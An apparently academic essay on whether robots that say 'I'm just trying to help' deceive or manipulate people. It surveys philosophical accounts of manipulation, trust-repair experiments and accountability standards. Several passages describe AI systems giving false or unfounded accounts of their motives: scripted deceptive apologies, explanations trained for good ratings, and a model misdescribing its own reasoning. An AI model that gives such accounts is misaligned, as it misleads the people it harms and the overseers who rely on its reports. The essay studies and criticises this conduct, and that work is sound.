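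Giving every reason is impractical. As Arnold and colleagues point out, people in a street or a hospital room cannot wait for a complete audit. A robot could instead check whether it would still refuse if the reason it is about to give no longer applied. If so, it should mention its other reasons, at least when the listener might waste effort or take a risk without knowing them. The robot without rear sensors could have said, "I can't see behind me, and I can only take directions from people on my list." That takes a few seconds longer, but the person could then find someone on the list.

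## When talk of helping becomes manipulative

A robot that gives a false reason misinforms whoever asked. Step 4 of the argument is the more serious charge that it is manipulative to give a false or unfounded explanation in order to soften blame or win trust. Suppose a delivery robot runs over a woman's foot and plays a recording of "I'm just trying to help", though it has no aim of helping anyone. She was about to ring the company, but she feels a little mean about it and puts her phone away. Whether anyone has manipulated her depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

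### Four accounts of manipulation

On one popular account, concealment is what makes influence manipulative. Experts often describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and contrast it with honest and rational persuasion. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it more strictly, as influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The woman hears every word of the recording, and she may guess that the company wants to placate her, but she cannot easily discover that the words have no connection with how the robot works. Whether this counts as manipulation is unclear until someone specifies what has to be hidden.

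Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation need not be hidden. In an example from Anne Barnhill, a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes there. She can see what he is doing, but feels so guilty that she cancels her trip. Klenk also points out an odd consequence of requiring that manipulators succeed in hiding their influence. If the woman with the sore foot had read about the recording the night before, the company would not have manipulated her, even though it had done nothing differently.

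Another idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest example would be a subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without thinking. The recording gives the woman an apparent reason for leniency and she takes it into account, so it doesn't bypass her reason. Loosening the definition to cover every non-rational influence would make it too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that it would then cover dressing up for a job interview. Massimo Renzo proposes instead that manipulators exploit people's ability to reason. They intentionally interfere with someone's efforts to respond to the reasons that person has. His account fits the recording better, because the recording works only on people who think it fair to go easy on someone who meant well.

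Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. In 1996 he defined it as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Attention falls short if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. The woman now falsely believes that the robot meant well, and her guilt is misplaced. The definition fits nagging and peer pressure less well, because they need not trick anyone. Noggle has since extended his account to cover them, arguing that such pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which is also a mistake.

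On Klenk's account, someone manipulates another person if they aim to make that person do, think or feel something, and choose their method without regard to whether it reveals any reasons the person has for it. Klenk first called such influence "careless", but now prefers "indifferent" because, as *Rethinking Manipulation* explains, manipulators often plan painstakingly but don't care about showing people reasons. The account is deliberately broad. It covers a parent who distracts a toddler from a sweet shop with a song, and Klenk accepts this because he does not think manipulation is always wrong.

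### Lies, errors and bullshit

Lying is, roughly, saying what one believes to be false in order to make others believe it. If everyone at the company thinks the robot tries to help people, the recording is not a lie, even if they are wrong. The company could also deceive people without saying anything false, by having the robot lower its camera and back away slowly, as if ashamed. Strictly speaking, deceiving someone requires intending to create a false belief, so a company that creates one by accident has only misled people by mistake.

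In *On Bullshit* (1986), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described the bullshitter as a speaker who does not care whether what he says is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to depart from it, a bullshitter says whatever serves his purpose and may say something true by luck. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to language models in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They call text produced without concern for truth "soft" bullshit, and reserve "hard" bullshit for cases in which the speaker also tries to mislead listeners about the speaker's aims. If a robot's language model produces "I'm just trying to help" and nothing ties the sentence to the robot's goals, the sentence is at least soft bullshit.

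Frankfurt's bullshitter does not care about truth, while Klenk's manipulator does not care whether the people being influenced have good reason to go along. Someone who pads out an after-dinner speech with invented anecdotes does not care about truth, but may not be trying to get the guests to do anything. An advertiser who checks every claim and then uses whichever true ones sell the most cares about truth, but may not care whether customers have good reason to buy. The two kinds of indifference often occur together, as in Klenk's example of people who share fake news to show which group they belong to, without caring whether they inform anybody.

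### Three designers and one recording

Imagine three designers who each give the robot the same recording. One knows that the robot has no aim of helping and wants people to think that it has. Another uses software that tries out a dozen lines on the street and keeps whichever cuts complaints the most, and this designer has never asked whether any of them is true. The last believes, on decent but misleading evidence, that training gave the robot an aim of helping, and wants bystanders to know why it acted as it did. The accounts give these verdicts on whether each designer manipulates the woman:

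| Account | Knows the line is false | Keeps whatever cuts complaints | Sincerely believes the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, if the missing aim counts as hidden | Only if hiding can be unintentional | Only if hiding can be unintentional |
| Bypassing reason | No | No | No |
| Exploiting reason (Renzo) | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Trickery (Noggle) | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Indifference (Klenk) | Yes | Yes | No |

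The sincere designer misleads the woman as badly as the others do, but this is not manipulation under most of the accounts. Under some versions of the trickery account, introducing a faulty attitude is enough for manipulation, whatever the influencer thinks of that attitude. Unless these versions also require some further intention, the sincere designer counts as a manipulator, and so does anyone who honestly passes on a wrong train time.

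The designer who tests lines is the most contested case. On Noggle's trickery account, manipulation requires an attempt to lead someone into a faulty attitude, and this designer wanted only fewer complaints. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, regards such cases as a defect in the account. Klenk's example is software that tests several versions of a web page and automatically adopts the most effective one, which may turn out to be a manipulative design that nobody intended. A defender of Noggle could call this negligence and reserve the word "manipulation" for intentional acts. But there is a good reason to class the tester with the designer who knows the line is false. Learning that the robot has no aim of helping would give neither of them a motive to drop the recording as long as it kept complaints down, whereas the sincere designer would drop it.

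Arnold and colleagues complain that there is "no necessary connection" between the norm cited and how the system behaves. That complaint is closer to Klenk's account than to Noggle's, since it concerns words that someone would use whether or not they fitted. But a robot's architecture cannot show why anyone chose its words. If a robot has no norm of helping, an explanation that cites one is false or unfounded, but whether it is manipulative depends on how someone came to choose it. The sincere designer's robot has no such norm, yet the designer does not manipulate anyone. A company whose robot really does aim to help could still manipulate people by choosing the explanation only because it quietens them.

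Step 4 partly allows for this, because it mentions the aim of softening blame or winning trust. Under it, though, a sincere designer would still count as manipulative for hoping that people will forgive the robot once they hear its supposed reason, which is a common hope when people explain themselves. The step should also require that whoever chose the explanation knew it was unfounded or did not care whether it was. With that condition, the indifference account supports the charge of manipulation against both of the other designers, while the trickery account supports it clearly only against the one who knows the explanation is false.

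Even then, on Klenk's account, calling something manipulative does not by itself condemn it. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, but only when it infringes some other right. The obvious candidate here is the right to a truthful account of what happened, which someone injured by a machine surely has. "Crass" is easier to justify than "manipulative", because answering a hurt person with a stock phrase is crass even if the designer believed every word of it.

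### When nobody meant to manipulate

Even if the people behind a robot are responsible for its recording, they may not have planned to deceive anyone. Marcia Baron holds that it can be manipulative to want someone to do something while being reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne argues that manipulation does not even require a conscious aim. She describes a woman who gives neglectful relatives lavish presents that make them feel guilty, though she does not consciously intend this effect.

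Baron's standard can apply to an operator as well as a designer. Suppose a robot arrives at a care home with the recording switched off, because its makers made the recording for a toy. The manager hears that relatives complain less in homes that use the recording, and turns it on without asking whether the recording is true. The manager has done what the designer with the testing software did, and the makers may have done nothing wrong.

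When a language model composes the sentence, there may be no such decision. Suppose a company trains the model to get good ratings from bystanders, who give higher ratings to robots that say they meant well. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the general point that an assistant whose objective is to satisfy users may say things that make it seem more helpful than it is, though it is doubtful that the assistant can literally intend to deceive them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, study manipulation that system designers did not intend, and distinguish a system's incentives from its intent. The training in this example creates an incentive to claim good intentions, whether or not the model or anyone at the company intends to mislead.

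One response is to attribute the designer's intention to the system. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that evidence such as a product's stated purpose can reveal that intention. Its example is the companion chatbot Replika, whose makers advertised an "actual emotional connection". The paper accepts that this approach becomes more complicated when a learning system acts independently of its designer. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* proposes a concept of manipulation without intention, which would let us call the algorithm itself the manipulator.

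Klenk's account can also be applied without reference to intentions, by considering the function of an influence. If the model keeps producing the sentence because it earned good ratings in training, the sentence's function is to earn good ratings rather than to reveal reasons. The robot that learned to press walking sticks into people's hands was a similar case. Some philosophers prefer to say that such systems exert only "manipulation-like" influence, or manipulate in a looser sense.

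Calling the algorithm the manipulator may correctly describe how the influence arises, but an algorithm cannot compensate the woman or decide to train the next version differently. Another option, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to trace the manipulation to a designer who took too little care to prevent it. This seems the most useful approach here. A company that rewards a robot for pleasing the people it has bumped into can foresee that the robot will learn to say pleasing things. The company could reward claims about the robot's aims only when they match a record of the goals that were controlling it at the time. If the company has tried nothing like this, it is a poor defence to say that it never told the robot to make those claims.

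### What softens blame in experiments

The charge of manipulation matters partly because people seem to be influenced by what robots say about their motives. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 people, about robots that had to violate one norm to follow another. The researchers compared explanations, which gave a robot's reasons for acting, with justifications, which also cited the norms and values the action upheld. Justifications did more than explanations to reduce moral disapproval and restore the robot's perceived trustworthiness, even among people who thought it had made the wrong choice. The researchers conclude that people can blame a robot for a particular act and still believe it is generally able to make trustworthy decisions.

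The experiments compared types of reason, but they did not compare reasons that had guided a robot with reasons that had not. A company could overlook this and take the result as advice to have its robots cite values. A justification can earn trust in a robot's moral competence only by suggesting that the robot has some, and that suggestion is false if the words came from a script. It is also unclear how far the result applies to the case of the woman's foot, because the justifications in the experiments concerned a conflict between norms, in which following one meant breaking the other. "I'm just trying to help" names a value, but helping did not require the robot to run over her foot.

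In 2023 Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard tested something closer to an appeal to good intentions. They asked 341 people online to imagine rushing a dying friend to hospital in a car with a robotic assistant, which warned of police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. On arrival they learned there had been no police and asked the assistant why it had given them false information. Some people got no apology. For the others, the assistant apologised without admitting to a lie, confessed and apologised plainly or emotionally, or explained that it had feared they would drive recklessly and thought deception the best way to slow them down.

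No reply fully restored trust. The bare "I'm sorry", which concealed the lie, did best, perhaps because people assumed that the assistant had malfunctioned. Among the replies that admitted the lie, the most effective one explained it by a protective motive, but the researchers had scripted that motive and the assistant had no such concern. Both results should worry anyone who hopes that people will punish dishonest robots.

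*Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, compared apology, denial of responsibility and compensation as ways for a robot to repair trust after a failure of competence or integrity. Failures of integrity damaged people's moral trust more, while failures of competence affected their trust in the robot's performance. Denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation after both kinds of failure. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* adds explanation and silence to these strategies, and notes that earlier research on repairing trust had produced mixed results. Compensation has an ethical advantage over the other strategies because replacing a broken cup, for example, makes up for the loss whether or not the robot has a concept of helping.

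A robot can also change what people do by displaying feelings. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, describe an experiment in which people told a small humanoid robot to knock down towers of coloured cans. The robot had just built the red tower, and it protested when told to knock that one down. If people insisted, it eventually acted distressed, but it obeyed after three repeated requests. Nearly everyone who chose the red tower while others were still standing switched to another when the robot protested. Between a third and a half ended the task before the robot ran out of refusals. The protests still deterred people in later versions where a different robot had built the tower, the robot did not look human, or it communicated in text. Because the distress was only a display, it could not give people true information about suffering in the robot.

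Briggs and colleagues find these results encouraging, because a robot that can dissuade people might stop them from doing harm. But a company could use the same ability to protect itself from criticism. If its robot looked hurt when people complained about it, many might stop complaining.

The way a robot's actions are described may affect how much people blame it, even when the robot says nothing. In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, people judged stories about humans and robots whose actions had good or bad consequences. When the stories used words for mental states, people held the robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. When the researchers removed those words and clarified their question about responsibility, people attributed more intention and praise for good consequences. Because the researchers changed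 the stories and the question together, removing the words may not explain the whole reversal. They suggest that people default to charitable explanations unless the text mentions a blameworthy state of mind. If they are right, people may give a robot that hurts someone some benefit of the doubt before it says anything, and a claim to have meant well would add to it.

People's objections to a robot's false display seem to depend on whom the display served. In a 2024 study, Andres Rosero and colleagues asked each of 498 people about one of three cases. A care robot told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would be home soon, a cleaning robot secretly filmed a home, or a robot complained of pain while moving furniture. People disapproved most of the filming and were most accepting of the lie to the patient. They found the pretence of pain about as deceptive as that lie but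 approved of it less. A recorded "I'm just trying to help" is most like the pretence of pain, because it also claims an inner state that the robot lacks. Many participants blamed the robots' developers or owners for the deceptions they found unacceptable, especially the filming, as Baron's account would suggest.

### Three defences of the recording

A company might say that its recording is a courtesy nobody takes literally. Shlomo Cohen's recent work on manipulation gives this defence some support. He argues that people constantly use non-rational influence to reduce awkwardness and put one another at ease, and that this "social lubricant" is too useful for manipulation to be inherently bad. On his view, even if the recording is manipulative, it may be as harmless as laughing at a colleague's joke.

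Some phrases, such as "excuse me," do make a collision less unpleasant without telling anyone why it happened. But if the recording reduces complaints more than "excuse me" would, that is most likely because people believe some of what they hear. A company could test this by telling half of its listeners that the bumper triggers the recording after every knock, including knocks against lamp posts. If the recording soothed both halves equally, that would be good evidence that it was a mere courtesy, but if it soothed only the people who hadn't been told, it worked by misinforming them. Either way, the success of a bare "I'm sorry" in the driving experiment suggests that a company could be polite without making claims about what its robot was trying to do.

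The defence from comfort is stronger. A robot might be moving a frightened man with dementia from his bed to a chair. He may fall if he struggles, and "I'm just trying to help" calms him. Most philosophers accept that manipulation can be justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of manipulating a friend to keep her from returning to an abusive partner whom she has freely decided to leave. This seems right on balance, but supporting her without manipulation would have been better. According to Renzo, something is still wrong in such cases because the manipulator, though he makes the other person's good his own goal, does not treat her as free to decide how to pursue it.

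The people in the 2024 study who tolerated the lie to the Alzheimer's patient would probably tolerate this recording too. But "you're safe, I'm moving you to your chair" might calm the man just as well, and could be entirely true. A care home that wants to use the recording should at least try sentences like that first. The defence also depends on who benefits. Calming the man helps him avoid a fall, but calming the woman with the sore foot does nothing for her and spares the company a complaint. Calm could even harm someone in Cogo Guebara's position, because a patrol robot that soothed her with talk of helping might have delayed the call to 911.

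Finally, the company could say that the recording truthfully reports the company's purpose, which was to build a robot that helps people. That purpose may be real, but "we built this robot to help people" would report it more accurately, and the company would have to explain why it preferred the other wording. If it tested both and chose "I'm just trying to help" because people forgave the robot more readily, it didn't choose those words to report its purpose. People who heard the more accurate wording might well ask why the company lets the robot drive over their feet, a question the recording discourages.

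### A true sentence that deflects a fair complaint

Suppose a hospital robot aims to help and represents a norm of helping that guides what it does. While bringing a patient a blanket, it drives down a crowded corridor at full speed and hits a visitor's ankle. "You were going much too fast," he says. "I'm just trying to help," the robot replies. The reply accurately explains why the robot made the trip, but it doesn't address the visitor's complaint about the speed.

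Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, distinguish harm caused by a robot's faulty assessment from harm caused by its choice, such as taking a faster route over a safer one. The hospital robot chose speed. Its reply draws attention away from that choice and towards a motive that nobody questioned. On Noggle's account, this can be trickery even though every word is true, because a trick can induce faulty attention as well as faulty belief. The visitor ends up thinking about the patient when he should be thinking about whether the robot will hit somebody else. The reply can also make a reasonable person feel guilty for standing his ground, as can the father's talk of being sick with fear, which may have been sincere.

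Whether anyone has manipulated him depends again on how the robot came to say it. If the robot answers every "why" with its current goal because its designers thought people wanted to know it, its bad answer is a mistake. If the designers or the training favoured this reply because it ends arguments, the reply is manipulative on the indifference account, however well the robot's architecture represents helping. Arnold and colleagues' requirement that norms genuinely guide the system would not rule out such manipulation.

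A good aim can still be part of a fair answer. If the robot had been carrying a defibrillator to someone whose heart had stopped, "I'm taking a defibrillator to room 6" would explain its speed, and the visitor could judge whether the errand justified bruising his ankle. Delivering a blanket does not justify the same speed, so the robot could say that it was going too fast, slow down, and tell him where to report it.

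## Shared standards that could justify such talk

The visitor with the bruised ankle can report the hospital robot only if someone takes such reports, and that person needs to know what the robot is allowed to claim. Arnold and colleagues had a rule for such claims in mind when they called for a shared and accountable standard. Their robot that refuses to give out an answer during a test is a small example of such a standard.

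### The parts of an accountable standard

The example suggests five things that such a standard should include:

1. A public criterion. Students, teachers and the robot's makers all know that supplying an answer counts as helping and that handing out paper does not.
2. A link to how the robot decides. The robot refuses because there is a test, so it would answer the same question once the test was over.
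3. A way for outsiders to check. An invigilator could read the rule, or put a question to the robot after the test and see whether it answers.
4. A way to contest what the robot says. A student who has permission for extra help could ask a teacher to overrule the refusal.
5. A person or body that answers for failures. If the robot gives half the class the answers, the school has to explain why and put things right.

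Arnold and colleagues mention only the criterion and its link to the architecture, but other work spells out what "accountable" could mean. *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* (Chopra and Singh, 2018) describes accountability as a relation in which one party has the standing to expect certain conduct from another and to demand an account of it. The paper distinguishes this from traceability, the ability to find out who did what. A patient can hold a hospital accountable for a loss of privacy even if nobody can trace the attacker who caused it. Similarly, Alice is still accountable if she gets around a perfect tracking system by having Bob act for her. A robot's log can therefore help people check what the robot says, but it doesn't make anyone accountable for it.

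Accountability also differs from punishment. In another of Chopra and Singh's examples, a nurse must not give a controlled drug without a doctor's prescription, and risks losing his bonus if he does. Losing the bonus would not free him from having to explain himself. If he gives the drug to a patient whose heart has stopped, nobody will punish him and people may even praise him, but he still has to account for what he did. By the same reasoning, a company that sends a voucher to the woman whose foot its robot ran over still owes her an explanation.

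The test is an easier case than most because the robot is refusing to help. In an examination room, "helping" means something specific that nobody may do, and a robot can refuse to do it without claiming anything about its own aims. A robot that says "I'm just trying to help" is claiming an aim, so a standard for that sentence has to cover what the robot is pursuing as well as which actions count as help.

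### A robot that refuses to give the answer

Wen, Han and Williams, in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, programmed a robot much like the one in the example. Its rule about exams looks roughly like this:

taking_exam(s) ∧ Rel(r, s, Teacher, Student) ⇒ F give_answer(r, s)

Under one rule, a robot must not give a student an answer if it is the student's teacher and the student is taking an exam. When a student named Jesse asks for the answer to question 7, the program looks for a rule that forbids answering and whose conditions match its stored facts. If it finds one, it builds its refusal from the parts of that rule, so the refusal is based on the same rule as the decision. If someone deleted the fact that Jesse was taking an exam, the program would find no rule against answering.

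When the program refuses, it can say only that it cannot give the answer, or it can also mention the exam, the relationship between teacher and student, or both. If it mentions only the relationship, it says that "a good teacher should not give their student answers". This is broader than the robot's rule, which applies only during exams. A student who believed it might not ask again the next day, when the robot would be free to answer. So an explanation can overstate a norm even when a program assembles it directly from the rule that guided the robot.

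Wen and colleagues tested the four kinds of refusal with 120 people, using videos set in an office, an exam room, a machine shop and a conference room. They conclude that a robot needs a detailed model of its listener to select the kind that works best for trust and understanding. This conclusion is useful to designers, but a shared standard also has to rule out a refusal that misstates the rule, even if people like it.

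The rule also doesn't cover hints. If Jesse asked which formula to use, the rule wouldn't forbid the robot to answer, although any teacher would call that helping. Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that machines need to learn the "spirit of a norm", which rigid interpretation often misses, and that this takes common-sense inference as well as learning from data. The spirit of the exam rule is presumably that a test should show what students can do alone. A robot that could apply that spirit would refuse to name the formula but would read a question aloud to a student who had forgotten her glasses.

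### Norms that extend beyond the robot

People know that a test is in progress largely from things outside their heads, such as the sign on the door, the clock and the invigilator's instructions. In 2022 Arnold and Scheutz used this kind of observation to revise the account of where a robot's norms are. They drew on the idea of the "extended mind", which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers illustrated in 1998 with Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease. Otto writes a museum's address in a notebook and looks it up when he wants to go there. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for him what memory does for other people.

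Arnold and Scheutz similarly propose that a norm can be a system that includes external cues and the way people and machines apply the norm together. They think people and robots may have to work out together whether a norm applies and what an incomplete one requires. For example, a robot might know that it must not help during tests but be unsure whether a practice paper counts as a test. If it asks the teacher, the answer becomes part of the norm that guides the robot.

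This only partly weakens the demand for an internal representation. The robot no longer has to contain the whole norm, since it can rely on the sign or the teacher for part of it. But Otto's notebook guides him only because he reads it and acts on what he reads. Likewise, a sign on the door guides a robot only if something in the robot registers the sign and affects its behavior. Arnold and Scheutz still want the guidance to be explicit.

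Scheutz has continued to defend explicit representations. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little write that agents with explicit norms can cite them to justify an action, even if two norms conflict. They think agents that have only learned to behave acceptably cannot genuinely explain why they acted as they did.

Scheutz and Little's own system shows that a rule can be explicit without being a shared standard. The system learns norms by watching others shop in a simulated supermarket. If every shopper it has seen takes the same action in a given situation, it records the action as obligatory, and it treats actions it has never seen as forbidden. It infers that a shopper must have a basket at some point if all the shoppers it watches pick one up. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action recorded as obligatory may just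 be the best one available. If someone asked such a robot why it had taken a basket to buy one lemon, it could cite an explicit rule that had really guided it, but no shop has that rule. Comparing the robot's rules with what shopkeepers demand would expose the mistake.

The extended view also makes it harder to tell who is at fault when something goes wrong. Suppose a teacher forgets to take down the "Test in progress" sign, and the next day the robot refuses to help a student revise. The robot has read the sign correctly and explained its refusal accurately. The student needs someone who can see that the sign is wrong and remove it. Spreading a norm across people and objects therefore makes it more important to name someone who is responsible for the whole arrangement.

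### Could a robot answer for itself?

In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) argues that robots that reliably followed moral rules could be morally responsible. She starts from the philosopher P. F. Strawson's view that the moral community consists of those who are fitting targets for responses such as blame, resentment and gratitude, because they can meet society's basic demands. Whether robots could belong then depends on what those demands are in practice.

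Gogoshin argues that these shared standards mostly concern behaviour. People cannot see one another's motives, and they seldom ask why someone did the right thing. Blame works largely by making wrongdoing unpleasant. Suppose a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment may lead him to keep his next promise, but perhaps only because resentment hurts, though the promise would have bound him even if his friend had not minded. Gogoshin argues that if blame shapes and tests only conduct, then reliable conduct is enough for moral responsibility, and a robot could in principle achieve it. Gogoshin leaves open whether engineers can build such a robot.

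Even if this is right, it doesn't show that a well-behaved robot may say it is trying to help. In saying so, the robot makes a claim about its aim. Gogoshin grants that people ask about motives after someone has done wrong, which is when a robot is likely to make this claim. Being a member of the moral community doesn't make what someone says about their motives true. The man at the sports bar, for example, would still be a member if he falsely claimed that he had been ill.

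Gogoshin also accepts that robots could not do everything people want from a wrongdoer. They cannot feel guilt, and it is unclear what forgiving them would involve. Blaming a robot could leave the injured person unsatisfied and make the robot a scapegoat for others. Gogoshin therefore proposes "alternative accountability structures", institutions that take responsibility on behalf of those who cannot and give the people wronged somewhere to turn. Gogoshin thinks society already needs these institutions for some people, such as those struggling with addiction or mental disorder. For a commercial robot, the obvious places to start are the company that chose to sell it and the organisation that chose to use it.

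### The objection to moral language

Others object to talk of moral machines itself. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, question whether anyone needs robots that reason morally. Scheutz had written that only morally competent robots could minimise harm to people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that lawnmowers have guards over their blades, and that nobody has proposed making lawnmowers moral. A therapy dog in a care home needs training to be safe with residents, but it does not have to reason about ethics.

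Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use a borrowed phrase to call the word "moral" a "linguistic 'trojan horse'" that brings in human concepts that play no part in how a computer works. They think the word invites people to believe that a robot may care about them, which could also make the robot easier to sell. They recommend calling such machines "safe robots", and they propose a moratorium on commercialising robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

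"Helping" implies less than "moral". People say that a therapy dog helps residents without crediting it with ethics. But when a robot says "I'm helping", and especially "I'm trying to help", the word can suggest much of what van Wynsberghe and Robbins object to. Their substitute, "safe", doesn't work here, since a robot kept in a cupboard is safe but helps nobody. It would be better for the robot to name the task, as in "I'm taking blood samples to the laboratory".

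Arnold and colleagues (2021) reply that explanations citing norms make the norms in a robot's design more explicit and easier to trace, and that they neither excuse designers nor imply that the robot is moral. This answers the worry that moral language shifts responsibility onto machines well, because once a rule is written down, people can ask who wrote it. It answers the trojan horse objection less well. An engineer can trace "helping" to a rule about handing over objects, but a patient hears only the word and may think the robot is concerned about her. To prevent this, a standard has to restrict the robot to words whose ordinary meaning fits the criterion.

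### Technical standards

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, has published two technical standards that bear on such explanations. IEEE (2022) describes the first, IEEE 7001, as a set of testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, from care robots to chatbots. The standard does not specify how designers should reach those levels.

Alan Winfield, who built the robot that kept others from falling into a hole, helped draft the transparency standard IEEE P7001. Winfield, Booth and colleagues explain in *IEEE P7001* that the 2021 draft defined transparency as passing on information that is honest (neither false nor deceptive), relevant to the causes of what the system did, and meaningful to whoever receives it. A recording that plays whenever a bumper registers a knock would fail this definition, because it has nothing to do with why the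 robot hit someone.

The draft has separate levels for five groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. For users, the lowest level requires a manual. A robot reaches level 3 if it can answer the question "why did you just do that?" and level 4 if it can say what it would do in an imagined situation. For investigators, the lowest level requires a recording of the robot's surroundings, and at level 4 the robot must also log the reasons for its main decisions. The draft requires less for bystanders. At the lowest level, a robot must be easy to recognize as a machine and must identify itself as one.

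A system can comply by reaching the lowest level for just one of the five groups, so Winfield and colleagues warn that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading. In one of their examples, an imaginary company planning a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals decides to provide a manual and an interactive guide, and to log the robot's main decisions but not the reasons for them. The company leaves out the function for answering "why" because the robot will have only a few behaviours. These choices are sensible for a vacuum cleaner that makes no claims about its motives. But a delivery robot that says it is helping should have to answer "why" and log its reasons, because otherwise nobody will be able to check the claim.

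Another example is a talking teddy bear, which might lead a child to believe that it cares. Its imaginary makers tell parents in the manual how to reduce this risk, and the bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes up. Neither measure would stop the bear from telling the child that it was trying to help.

*How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, from IEEE's standards association, presents the standard as a tool for designers and operators to assess their own systems. The association also runs a certification programme that covers transparency and accountability. An outside certificate would be more convincing than a company's own assessment, but it could still leave unclear what the company means by "helping".

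The other standard, IEEE 7007, defines terms. IEEE (2021) describes it as a set of ontologies, or formal vocabularies of concepts, definitions and axioms, that people in robotics and ethics can use to communicate precisely. The ontologies cover norms and ethical principles, privacy, transparency and accountability, and the management of ethical violations, according to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *RAS Standard Receives IEEE SA Emerging Technology Award*. Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, say that ontologies can provide a framework for meeting ethical requirements.

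A shared vocabulary would let a hospital and a manufacturer agree in a contract on what counts as a norm or a violation, but it would not show that anything in the robot fits the definitions. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Ontological Standard for Ethically Driven Robotics and Automation Systems* (2021), states that users of the standard must find the appropriate ethical criteria themselves, and that conforming to this voluntary standard does not amount to complying with any regulation.

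### The EU AI Act and the companies' own rules

The European Union's AI Act has the force of law. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The ban can apply even if the company did not intend the harm. It would probably not cover the recording in the case of the woman who puts her phone away instead of complaining about her foot, because the recording has probably not caused her significant harm. It would more plausibly cover a patrol robot that calmed someone into not calling an ambulance.

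Since August 2026 the Act has also required companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, as it may well be with a wheeled robot in a corridor. Even where the rule applies, it doesn't cover what the system is trying to do, so a robot could correctly announce that it was a machine and then claim, with no basis, that it was trying to help. The Act does let anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken it complain to a national authority.

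Companies have also written their own rules. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its general-access Claude models. Anthropic uses it in training, unlike the robot constitutions that engineers put in a prompt. Under it, Claude should not deceive or manipulate people, even with white lies, or misrepresent its own reasoning. These rules come closer than either IEEE standard to regulating what a machine says about its motives. But a model can follow them as well as it is able and still describe itself wrongly, as Claude did when it said it had added two numbers by the method taught in school. If Claude only produced a robot's speech, it would also need a reliable record of what the robot's other programs had done.

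Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal reported that month that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. A hospital would want a delivery robot to follow all these rules, but a robot could do so and still give a false reason for blocking a door.

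These documents also differ in whom they bind and who checks:

| Document | Whom or what it binds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | Organisations that choose to adopt it | The organisation itself or an assessor it hires |
| IEEE 7007 | Organisations that choose to adopt it | The organisation itself or its partners |
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU | Public authorities and courts |
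| Anthropic's constitution | General-access Claude models, through training | Anthropic, though outsiders can test the models |
| Microsoft's draft code | Nothing yet; a revised version is due to guide Microsoft's models from 2027 | Microsoft |

None of the rules described here says when a robot may claim to be helping. The question is probably too specific for a law or general standard, because the answer depends on where the robot works and what people there need.

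### A standard for a hospital delivery robot

A hospital could write its own standard for a robot that carries medicines, blankets and samples between wards. It might post these rules on every ward:

- The robot may say "I'm helping" only while it is making a delivery that a patient or a member of staff has requested for that patient's care, and only as long as the patient still wants or needs it.
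- It must say whom it is helping and how, without revealing anything private. For example, it could say, "I'm helping a patient on this ward by bringing a blanket."
- The sentence must depend on the same order that directs the robot's movements. If staff cancel the order, the robot must change course and stop saying that it is helping.
- The robot must not answer a complaint by saying that it is helping. It must make way if it can, explain what it did, and say whom to contact.
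- The robot must log each use of the sentence, along with the order and the reasons for its route. An auditor who works for neither the hospital nor the manufacturer checks a random sample every month.
- Anyone can dispute what the robot says by telling a nurse, who can stop the robot or send it elsewhere.
- The director of nursing answers for what the robot says, and must withdraw the sentence if the robot keeps misusing it.

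These rules do not require the robot to have a concept of helping or to represent a norm of helping. It must represent the order, the patient and whether the order still stands. Nurses judge that a blanket would do the patient good, so the standard depends on the kind of extended norm that Arnold and Scheutz describe. It works only if nurses keep the orders up to date.

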